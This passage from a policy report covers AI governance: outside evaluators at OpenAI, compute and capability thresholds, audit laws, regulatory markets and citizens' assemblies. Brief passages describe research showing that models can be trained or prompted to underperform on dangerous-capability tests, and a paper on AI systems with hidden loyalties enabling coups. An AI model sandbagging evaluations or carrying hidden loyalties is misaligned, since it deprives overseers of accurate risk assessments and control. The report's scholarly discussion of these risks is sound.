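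| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls; four months | OpenAI pre-approves the staff whom assessors may question | Redactions; claims based on staff interviews need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | OpenAI decides on each request for more | Redactions; no results about models used only inside OpenAI |

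Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, the company may not ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of that agreement. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which of its requests the company refused, but it acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

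METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI acknowledged that this is less than METR had proposed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the four projects but objects that none checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

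Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complaining that no assessor can read OpenAI employees' internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors may ask to speak to staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance.

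Employees may still hesitate to speak. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*.

These terms are still better than what outsiders had before. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with worse judgment than their own, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). But Transluce's six weeks began only in early December, so the public won't see what its pilot produces until 2027. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports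 in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is sensible for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but less so for a finding that the company broke a promise.

### Why promises and orders change

Anthropic's original framework committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. A new version on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment, so Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while rivals raced ahead. The company also argued that testing was too immature to establish whether a model was dangerous, and that governments had been slow to act. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable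 safeguards.

The reasoning is coherent, since a careful company that stops may fall behind careless ones. But the same reasoning would apply whenever a promise became hard to keep, which is when the public would need it kept. California's frontier law helps a little by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks and to publish their reasons within 30 days of any material change. It does not stop them from rewriting the frameworks.

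Executive action can be just as short-lived. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. That May, the Commerce Department withdrew Biden's rule on worldwide AI chip sales two days before companies had to comply, arguing that it would stifle innovation.

The next president takes office on 20 January 2029. Under the simple model of the race, the chance that transformative AI arrives after that date is 69% if the median wait from December 2026 is four years, and 48% if it is two. The risk that a successor will revoke an executive order therefore matters more on longer timelines, while on shorter ones the greater risk is that the president who signed it will change his mind.

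Some measures do last. The 2022 chip controls survived a change of party, though in a looser form, and the AI Safety Institute that Biden's administration created continues under a new name, CAISI. Voluntary practices can also become law, as publishing safety frameworks did in California.

### Governing without the legislature

When a president or a company acts alone, nobody has to defend the decision in a legislature or win a vote on it. Six executives and a president could agree on how to audit an industry without hearing from anyone who opposed them. The public did not choose the evaluators or the questions they ask. In Lazar and Pascal's terms, outsiders get some input but no control. The accord could also delay binding rules if legislators accept it as a substitute.

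Scholars of emergency powers have long worried that temporary delegations of power become permanent. In *The Law of the Exception*, John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino (2004) observe that legislatures in modern democracies usually respond to a crisis by passing ordinary statutes that give the executive special powers, rather than by suspending the constitution. These powers can outlast the crisis. Similarly, after the main US export control statute lapsed in 2001, presidents kept the controls in force under a declared national emergency until Congress replaced the statute in 2018.

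Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2010) defend strong executives in *The Executive Unbound*. They argue that legislatures and courts act too slowly and know too little to control a modern president during a crisis, and that public opinion and elections are the real restraints. The slow pace of AI legislation fits their view of legislatures, but their confidence in public opinion and elections assumes that a president will continue to need the public's cooperation.

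Advanced AI could weaken that assumption. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that people who seize power have always needed soldiers and officials to obey them, and that refusals have stopped some attempts. If AI could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a leader would need far fewer people to cooperate. The paper describes three dangers: AI systems built to be loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that a developer builds into AI systems, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable systems.

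These dangers involve systems more capable than today's, and we have no past cases to test the argument on. Still, the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department was partly about surveillance and autonomous weapons, two uses that would reduce a government's dependence on people. The obstacle was a private company's contract terms. People who welcomed the result still have reason to be uneasy about relying on a company's contract, because no voter chose Anthropic's management to decide what the military may do, and another company could accept the terms that Anthropic refused.

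Power is also becoming more concentrated within the executive. On 4 October 2026, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy and report within 120 days. Andrew Ferguson, one of its four leaders, also chairs the FTC, so he will help write the president's AI policy while his agency investigates companies affected by that policy.

### Time limits, reports and courts

Defenders of fast executive action reply that it can be democratic if the legislature and the courts can end it. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed one method in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A president could act alone for a short time, after which the powers would lapse unless the legislature voted to extend them. Each extension would last two months, and the vote required would rise from a simple majority to 60%, 70% and eventually 80%.

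US law works almost the other way round. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can renew an emergency every year by giving notice, and Congress can end one only by passing a law, which the president may veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House could not override him. An emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in 1979 is still in force.

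A time limit on government powers over AI is a strong check only if someone outside the executive must agree to an extension. The FRONTIER Act's 90-day orders against dangerous models would not meet this condition, because the Secretary of Commerce could renew them by making a new finding of danger.

Reporting to the legislature has already had some value. Outsiders know that Commerce approved nearly 880,000 chips for China because the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records on 19 November 2026. The records ran only to May, so legislators were debating chip limits with information six months old. A legal duty to report approvals each month would take little effort to meet. Evaluators could also give a congressional committee the evidence that companies redact from public reports. Transluce will already send its unredacted findings to a safety committee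 of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is not accountable to voters.

Courts sometimes move quickly. President Truman seized steel mills on 8 April 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later. But when Trump imposed worldwide tariffs under an emergency statute in April 2025, the Court took until February 2026 to strike them down. Judges have less power over export controls on AI chips, because Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual review of agency decisions. Courts are also better at stopping a president than at making one act. If officials saw alarming test results and did nothing, a judge would rarely have grounds to intervene, so Congress or the voters would have to respond.

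## Laws and bodies designed to keep pace with AI

Courts can rarely make officials act, so a legislature may want to settle some decisions in advance. It can write a law whose duties take effect automatically when a model crosses a set threshold, or let an expert body update rules that legislators have no time to revisit.

### Why rules fall behind

The legal scholar Gary Marchant named the "pacing problem" in 2011: companies develop technology faster than legislatures, agencies and courts can adapt the law. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argue that, besides being slow to change, statutes and court rulings are poor tools for controlling AI because its own designers cannot fully predict its behavior.

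Acting earlier also has a drawback, because while a technology is new and easy to change, nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is entrenched. David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) applies it to AI and concludes that governments will have to regulate under uncertainty. Adaptive laws are meant to make early mistakes easy to correct. The table compares the main devices.

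| Device | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated authority | Goals and limits in a statute | An agency | Detailed rules | The agency does nothing, or a court finds it went too far |
| Trigger | A measurement | Whoever measures | A duty that starts automatically | The measurement stops tracking the danger |
| Sunset clause | An expiry date | The legislature | Renewal, revision or lapse | Opponents block renewal, or members renew without looking |
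| Review clause | A deadline | An agency or committee | Recommendations | Nobody acts on them |
| Standing expert body | A mandate and evidence | Appointed experts | Technical decisions | Industry influence, or no agreed measure of success |

### Delegated authority

In American drug law, Congress has delegated power to respond to opponents who adapt quickly. In the early 1980s, chemists were slightly altering illegal drugs to make substances that the law did not list. In 1984 Congress let the Attorney General temporarily ban a new substance that posed an imminent hazard to public safety. The Attorney General must consider factors listed in the statute, such as the pattern of abuse, and give 30 days' notice. A temporary ban can now last up to three years.

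In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to ban a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after the agency acted. Scientists complained that the ban also covered harmless or medically promising substances and made research on them harder.

In *The 30-Day problem*, Enow proposes a similar approach to AI, in which elected representatives set broad limits, experts decide quickly within them, and temporary rules inform permanent law. But officials usually need a developer's cooperation to test a private model, whereas a government chemist can analyse a seized drug without the maker's permission. Delegating power over AI would therefore be of little use unless officials could also demand access to models.

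### How a line at 10^26 operations ages

The threshold of 10^26 training operations in California's frontier law is easy to apply because a developer can calculate the number before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so future models below the threshold could be as capable as those above it today.

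Suppose the first model with some capability takes *C* operations to train, and the computation needed for that capability halves every *h* months. A developer can then match it without crossing the line after

*t* = *h* × log₂(*C*/10^26)

months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated *h* at about 8 months from models released between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was improving fourfold a year, which implies 6 months.

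| Operations used by the first model | *h* = 5 months | *h* = 8 months | *h* = 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| 5 × 10^26 | 12 months | 19 months | 33 months |
| 10^27 | 17 months | 27 months | 47 months |

Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. At the middle rate, another company could match Grok 4 with a fifth of the computation by about February 2027 and have no obligations under California's law. This may happen sooner, because METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that faster growth in training compute does not explain.

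DeepSeek's R1 was an early example of a capable model built on a base model below California's training threshold. In January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests, yet training its base model had taken about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold.

The table could exaggerate how quickly small models catch up. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the past efficiency gain came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. A fixed compute threshold also becomes too broad over time. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that developers will have trained 45 to 148 models with more than 10^26 operations each by the end of 2028, many of which will be far from the frontier by then.

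California's law directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can adopt them. The EU went further by letting the European Commission change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations itself. The Commission can also apply the strictest rules to a model below the threshold because of its test results or number of users.

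Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds like these as a first filter for identifying which models deserve a closer look. The thresholds catch most capabilities when they first appear, which gives regulators a year or more to study them before cheaper copies arrive. That time is valuable if the danger comes from surprise, but much less so if the danger is a model that helps people make weapons, because the cheaper copy would be just as dangerous and more people could afford to train it.

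### Capability triggers and their errors

A capability trigger would treat the expensive model and its cheaper successor alike. For example, strict duties could begin once a model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network at least half the time. The number of operations used to train it would not matter, but someone would have to measure its success rate.

Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at the British simulation. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is 7% to 65%, which is too wide to show whether the model is above or below the threshold. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take more than 300 attempts. Similarly, METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was 5 to 66 hours, which would not have shown whether the model had reached a 16-hour trigger.

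More attempts would not remove every error. A tester with poor tools or little time may miss what a skilled attacker could get the model to do. Davidson and colleagues (2023) found that techniques applied after training, such as giving a model better tools, often improved results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A model could therefore pass its test and cross the threshold a few months later. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) also showed that developers could prompt or train models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while performing normally on other tests. A company facing expensive duties would have a reason to do this, or to test less thoroughly.

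A legislature can decide in advance how to treat uncertain results. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, and suppose that restricting a safe model does one unit of harm and missing a dangerous one does *k* units. The expected harm is *p* × *k* if the model is left unrestricted and 1 − *p* if it is restricted, so restriction is better when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). If a miss is nine times as bad, restrictions should start at a 10% probability of danger. Technicians can estimate *p*, but *k* depends on how much risk the public will accept, so elected representatives should set it.

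The two triggers work best together. A low compute threshold could require testing, and the results could determine the remaining duties. The developer would have to show that a model falls below the level considered dangerous. A small developer that stayed under the compute threshold would still escape testing, unless an agency could also order tests of a particular model.

### Sunset and review clauses

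Sunset clauses force legislators to reconsider a law, but they also end the law if legislators can't agree to renew it. In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. Repealing the ban early would have required both chambers and the president to agree. For it to expire in 2004, only one of these "veto players," as Tsebelis calls them, had to refuse to renew it. An AI safety statute with a sunset clause would give the industry's allies the same opportunity to block renewal, at a date they could plan for.

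The same effect is useful when the law gives the government power over people. The section of the Patriot Act that the government used to collect phone records had an expiry date. Congress extended it several times before it lapsed in March 2020. Regular votes do not guarantee careful review, though. In September 2020 the House of Commons renewed Britain's Coronavirus Act by 330 votes to 24 after a debate of about 90 minutes.

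In 1984, Congress, frustrated by slow regulation of hazardous waste, gave a review deadline more force. It amended the law so that companies could no longer bury untreated waste after certain dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued treatment standards. This gave industry a reason to want the rules on time. The EPA issued the last major set of standards in May 1990, when the final ban was due.

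An AI law could copy this by halving its compute threshold each year unless legislators voted to keep it. Companies that wanted a different threshold would then have to ask for a vote, whereas at present they benefit when the legislature does nothing. But the automatic reductions could eventually cover university projects and small firms, and a divided legislature might fail to stop them.

### Standing expert bodies

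Britain's Monetary Policy Committee can make expert decisions quickly because it has a clear target and can act without a vote in Parliament. The government gives it a target of 2% inflation, and its nine members set interest rates to meet it. On 19 March 2020 they cut rates at a special meeting, eight days after their previous cut. The public can still see whether the committee is meeting its target, which it missed badly in October 2022, when inflation reached 11.1%.

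AI safety has no measure equivalent to the inflation rate. A body told to keep catastrophic risk "low" would have to decide what that meant. Outsiders could not easily tell whether it had succeeded, because years without a disaster could reflect good regulation or luck.

Expertise is another difficulty. In 2026 California legislators considered a seven-member commission on AI standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, cybersecurity and every other field that uses AI. It also objected that the commission's standards might work like regulations without the usual public comment and judicial review. The committee suggested specialist working groups and a formal rule-making process, which would have answered much of the objection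 but made the commission somewhat slower. Legislators later dropped the commission.

### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments set the goals of AI regulation and private firms do the technical work. They first set out the idea in a December 2019 draft of *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). A government would define an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators whose methods achieved it. Every company in the industry would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose which one and could switch. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on leniency, because the government would suspend or revoke the licence of any that missed the outcome.

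The proposal responds to two faults that Hadfield and Clark find in existing AI rules. Governments lack the skill to write technical requirements, and they often leave the work to industry standards bodies, whose members mostly work for the companies that will adopt the standards. This makes sense for specifying screw threads, but choosing a statistical measure of racial bias is a political decision. The public may also be unable to read the resulting standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for 14 AI standards, under a licence that forbade sharing them.

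They work through the example of a model that could help terrorists make biological weapons:

1. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed testing firm.
2. An expert group licenses firms whose tests give high confidence that even the best known attacks on a model would not help terrorists make listed toxins.
3. The group re-examines the firms often, and raises its requirements as attacks improve.
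4. With experience, it replaces some of its general judgments with specific measurements.

The standard could therefore become stricter without a new statute. But the expert group, rather than the legislature, would decide how much confidence counts as "high".

Hadfield and Clark concede that if there were only two or three developers, several regulators could not each find enough business or face a credible threat of losing it. They also expect oversight to become easier when a government supervises five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. This advantage disappears at the frontier, since only six companies signed the White House accord. Regulatory markets suit the thousands of companies that use AI in hiring or banking better than they suit the few that build the most capable models.

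#### How to pay a private regulator

Bova and colleagues modelled the regulators' incentives with evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whatever strategy earns more. Each regulator either invests in good testing or does almost none. AI companies see the regulator's choice, then decide whether to take precautions.

Paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch can teach them to be idle. Suppose good testing costs a regulator 1 unit per company and the bounty is 3 units. If good testing scares companies into behaving safely, a careful regulator earns no bounties and loses 1 unit per company, while an idle one loses nothing.

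Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator except those it finds missed a violation they should have caught. With a payment of 3, the careful regulator now earns 2, while the idle one earns nothing whenever the government discovers a violation it missed. The scheme therefore works only if the government can find some violations itself. The model also assumes 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which is far from the actual market.

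### What happens when companies pay their own auditors

Credit-rating agencies are the usual example of how private oversight can fail. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and could switch to another agency. The US commission on the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. Hadfield and Clark attribute the failure largely to weak oversight of the agencies themselves, which faced no formal supervision and little liability for mistakes.

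Who pays also appears to matter. Moody's started charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds and found that Standard & Poor's was stricter than Moody's until it also began charging issuers, after which the difference vanished.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013). Factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers randomly selected a group from 473 factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied,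 and the factories cut their pollution.

Inspectors could check a pollution reading by retesting the chimney, but it is much harder to check a claim that a model poses little catastrophic risk. Paying evaluators independently should still help, because it removes one reason to favour the client when a judgment is uncertain. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off governing boards and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. The cap would make it harder to hire qualified staff, because many of the people who know how to test frontier models learned to do it at the companies that build them.

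Apart from the problem of payment, a regulator that delegates testing needs enough money and skill to notice when the tests are bad. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Hadfield and Clark note that government inspectors had repeatedly warned that oversight was inadequate.

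### California's two auditing laws

California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The laws as enacted fall well short of creating a regulatory market.

Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating independent verification organisations, which are private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must review the criteria regularly as technology changes, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A verification organisation may take payment from the company it assesses, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Every year, the organisation must report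 its methods and any relevant changes in its funding to the agency and the legislature.

But the act's text, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), does not require any developer to use such an organisation. The state also does not set safety outcomes for these organisations to verify. Both mandatory use and state-set outcomes were essential to Hadfield and Clark's design.

An earlier draft gave companies a strong reason to volunteer for certification, because a developer would have had a complete defence in court if a certified model injured someone. Legislators weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, and then removed the presumption. The final act makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This avoids rewarding companies for finding a lenient certifier, but leaves them little reason to pay for certification.

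AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 1 January 2029, only people on a state register may sell or conduct audits of a company's compliance with California's AI laws. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules:

- Auditors may not have interests that would impair their independence, or review systems they helped to build.
- Nobody may audit work for which they had material responsibility as the company's employee in the previous 12 months.
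- Auditors must describe what they were unable to examine, and keep their records for at least ten years.
- Auditing firms may not punish employees who report misconduct to the state.

Accountants who follow their profession's own standards are exempt from several of these requirements. The auditor must give its report to the company, but neither has to publish it. Legislators removed a rule that would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final act only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they can still audit a company in the hope of working there later.

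These laws may matter most as preparation for mandatory audits. By July 2026, legislators had removed audit requirements from several California AI bills, including the frontier law. Business groups had argued that AI auditing barely existed as a profession and had no agreed standards. Keith reports that the tech lobbyist Matt Schruers made a similar argument at the 1 December panel, saying that lawmakers must first define what an audit measures. But few firms will train auditors while nobody has to hire them. A register and public criteria could help the profession develop, as could Illinois's mandatory audits, which begin a year before California's register opens.

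California's timetable is slow for a state law. AB 1405's deadline moved from January 2027 to January 2029. Under the simple model of the race, the register has a 70% chance of opening before transformative AI arrives if the median wait for that AI, counted from December 2026, is four years, and a 49% chance if it is two. Cost does not explain the delay well, since the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimated cost of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version.

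### What US courts allow Congress to delegate

Federal agencies have less freedom to stretch old statutes than they used to. Courts had deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law since 1984, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what the law means. The Court added that Congress may still explicitly give an agency discretion, and judges then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A statute that required an agency to revise the 10^26 figure as efficiency improved would therefore have a sound legal basis.

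The "major questions" doctrine is a greater obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes decisions of vast economic and political significance. Stopping the release of a frontier model would probably qualify, given how much companies have invested. Courts applying the doctrine are suspicious of broad wording, which legislators will be tempted to use to cover dangers they cannot foresee. It is safer for a law to name specific powers, such as ordering a halt to training, and to describe the dangers that justify them in general terms.

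Congress must also give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is usually easy to do. In 1991 the Court unanimously upheld the temporary drug bans. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a telephone subsidy fund by six to three, even though a private company helped to calculate the charges, because the Federal Communications Commission kept the final say. A private body that tests models and reports to an agency should be allowed for the same reason. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators, which could collect fines and impose requirements themselves, would be more open to challenge.

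### Delegation in other democracies

European legislators can keep closer control of the powers they delegate than the US Congress can. The Commission's power to change the AI Act's compute threshold runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. Either can also revoke the power at any time or block a particular change within three months. Congress cannot keep the same control, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down congressional vetoes that bypass the president. It can overturn an agency's rule only by passing a resolution that the president may veto.

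In Britain, an act can let ministers make detailed rules, and sometimes amend the act itself, by an order that Parliament may reject but usually cannot change. This is fast, but scrutiny is weak, and the House of Commons last rejected such an order in 1979. Germany's constitution is stricter and requires a statute to specify the content, purpose and scope of any power to make rules. A British government could probably update an AI law more easily than an American one could, but it must first be willing to pass one, and the lack of a frontier AI bill shows that this can't be assumed.

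### Reorganising Congress

Congress could also change how it handles AI without passing a law. As many as eight House committees can claim jurisdiction over a broad bill like the Great American AI Act, and each can delay it. A majority of the House could create a select committee on AI when it adopts its rules in January 2027. Few other reforms of democratic institutions could be made that quickly.

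According to Lau and colleagues, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule out such a panel. Some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against it. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the contest for Democratic leader on 1 December. The winner, Chuck Schumer, has not taken a position.

A new panel would speed up legislation only if it could send bills to the floor. The House's select committee on China, created in 2023, can investigate and hold hearings but lacks that power. Congress gave much more power to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created by the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Its nine senators and nine representatives could send bills to both chambers, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep them fully informed. The members became experts, but they also came to promote the nuclear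 industry, and Congress abolished the committee in 1977 after years of criticism. A single AI committee would have fewer veto players than eight committees, but it would carry a similar risk because industry donors would have a much smaller group to win over.

House members have meanwhile set up a weaker but faster body, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Two Democrats and a Republican launched it in November 2026, and it already has more than two dozen members. When an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, the caucus plans to gather information from its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, work out what happened and advise Congress how to respond. It could brief colleagues within days, but a caucus is an informal group with no budget of its own and no power to demand documents, so it would depend on what companies and officials chose to tell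 it.

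## Citizens' assemblies and AI-assisted deliberation

In polls, most Americans say they want stronger rules for AI, but few have had reason to study what those rules could be. A citizens' assembly is a way to find out what people would want if they had studied the options. In one, residents chosen by lot hear evidence, debate it and make recommendations. If an assembly could do this in weeks, legislators could have informed public advice on AI long before the next election.

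### Choosing an assembly by lot

In November 2025 the AI centre at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organisers chose its members:

1. The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random, balanced by age and sex.
2. The organisers sent each person a letter with a questionnaire about AI, and 734 people answered it.
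3. Of these, 177 said they were willing to attend for four days.
4. The organisers set targets for age, sex, education and political views. They then adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to meet the targets as closely as possible, and drew 40 people.
5. When someone declined, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

The weighting corrected some of the bias among volunteers. University graduates made up 49% of the volunteers but 37.5% of the final group, so about 17% of the graduates who volunteered got a seat, compared with 28% of everyone else. But organisers can only balance traits they measure. More than 97% of the people invited did not volunteer, and they may have had less free time or less interest in AI than those who did. Forty people is also a small sample. If the population were evenly divided on a proposal, a random group of 40 would split 24 to 16 or more unevenly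 about a quarter of the time.

The members met over two weekends between 1 and 16 November. They questioned experts and two members of parliament, settled on five issues, and then wrote and approved 20 proposals. These included a federal office for AI, an independent audit body, and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. The organisers published the report in February 2026. The proposals are broad, so a legislature would still have to decide what the auditors should check.

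Most assemblies take longer. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, found that 89 of them averaged 85 members, nine days of meetings spread over 17 weeks, and a cost of £758,094. Citizens' juries, which are smaller, averaged five days over nine weeks and cost £83,932. The cost averages cover fewer events because not all organisers reported their costs. Ireland's first assembly, which considered abortion and four other subjects, cost more than €2 million over two years, according to Echo Live's *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*. These sums are small for a national government. Leading the Future's spending on the 2026 elections was roughly fifty times the cost of an average assembly.

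### Polis and vTaiwan

Polis is an open-source program for consulting thousands of people at once. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. They cannot reply to one another, which prevents the usual online arguments. The program then groups people whose votes are similar.

To find statements that different groups accept, Polis multiplies together each group's level of agreement:

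score = ∏ (1 + *A*) / (2 + *N*)

where *N* is the number of people in a group who voted on the statement and *A* is the number who agreed. The added 1 and 2 stop a statement with very few votes from getting an extreme score.

Suppose one group has 800 people and another has 200. One statement has the support of 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one. A second statement has the support of 65% and 60%. The first would win a simple vote, with 76% support overall to the second's 64%. But Polis ranks the second higher, with a score of about 0.39 to the first's 0.18 or so.

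A high score does not amount to consensus on a policy, because Polis scores each statement separately and nobody has to weigh one against another. People may agree that a service should be both cheap and strictly regulated without saying which they would give up. The multiplication also makes the method vulnerable to fake accounts, so organisers need to verify who is voting. If someone created 100 accounts that Polis treated as a third group, and only 5% of them agreed with the second statement, its score would fall from 0.39 to about 0.02.

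Civic-minded programmers and the Taiwanese government set up vTaiwan around 2014, combining Polis with public meetings between officials, companies and citizens. In 2015 the process helped shape an amendment to company law and included a discussion about Uber. The government created a category of app-based taxis in 2016, with licensed drivers and insurance, in line with points the groups had agreed on. The dispute continued, however, as the legislature increased fines for unlicensed services and Uber suspended its operations in Taiwan for two months in 2017. In 2016, participants in a vTaiwan discussion about selling alcohol online agreed within weeks, but the legislature had not passed the resulting bill two years later.

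*From risk to revolution* (Krasodomski, 2023) also credits Polis discussions with changes to Taiwan's law on sharing intimate images without consent, but says other countries have not widely adopted vTaiwan's methods. The government never had to follow vTaiwan's conclusions, and the process worked best when ministers already wanted an answer.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis users write their own statements, whereas Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes statements for a group. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

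Participants usually worked in groups of five and spent about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each wrote a short opinion in private. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The system used the predicted rankings to run a simulated election. Participants then ranked the leading statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce revised versions for a final round.

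The main comparison used 75 groups of six, with one member of each group chosen at random to act as mediator. The mediators had training and could earn a bonus for writing a statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine took seconds to write a statement, while the human mediators needed several minutes.

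The system also changed some people's views. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. A comparison group of 372 people, who only read and rated one another's opinions, showed no such change. This is good evidence that mediation caused the change, but a human mediator might have had a similar effect, since an exploratory analysis found that views also converged when the human mediator's statement had won.

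Minority views were fairly well represented. People who held them made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the round of criticism. Overall, opinion still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Finally, 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity and other traits took part in a virtual assembly of three weekly one-hour sessions. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions, though the evidence was marginal for three of them. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The participants did not hear from experts or check facts, so these three hours cannot replace the nine days of an ordinary assembly.

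#### Criticism since 2024

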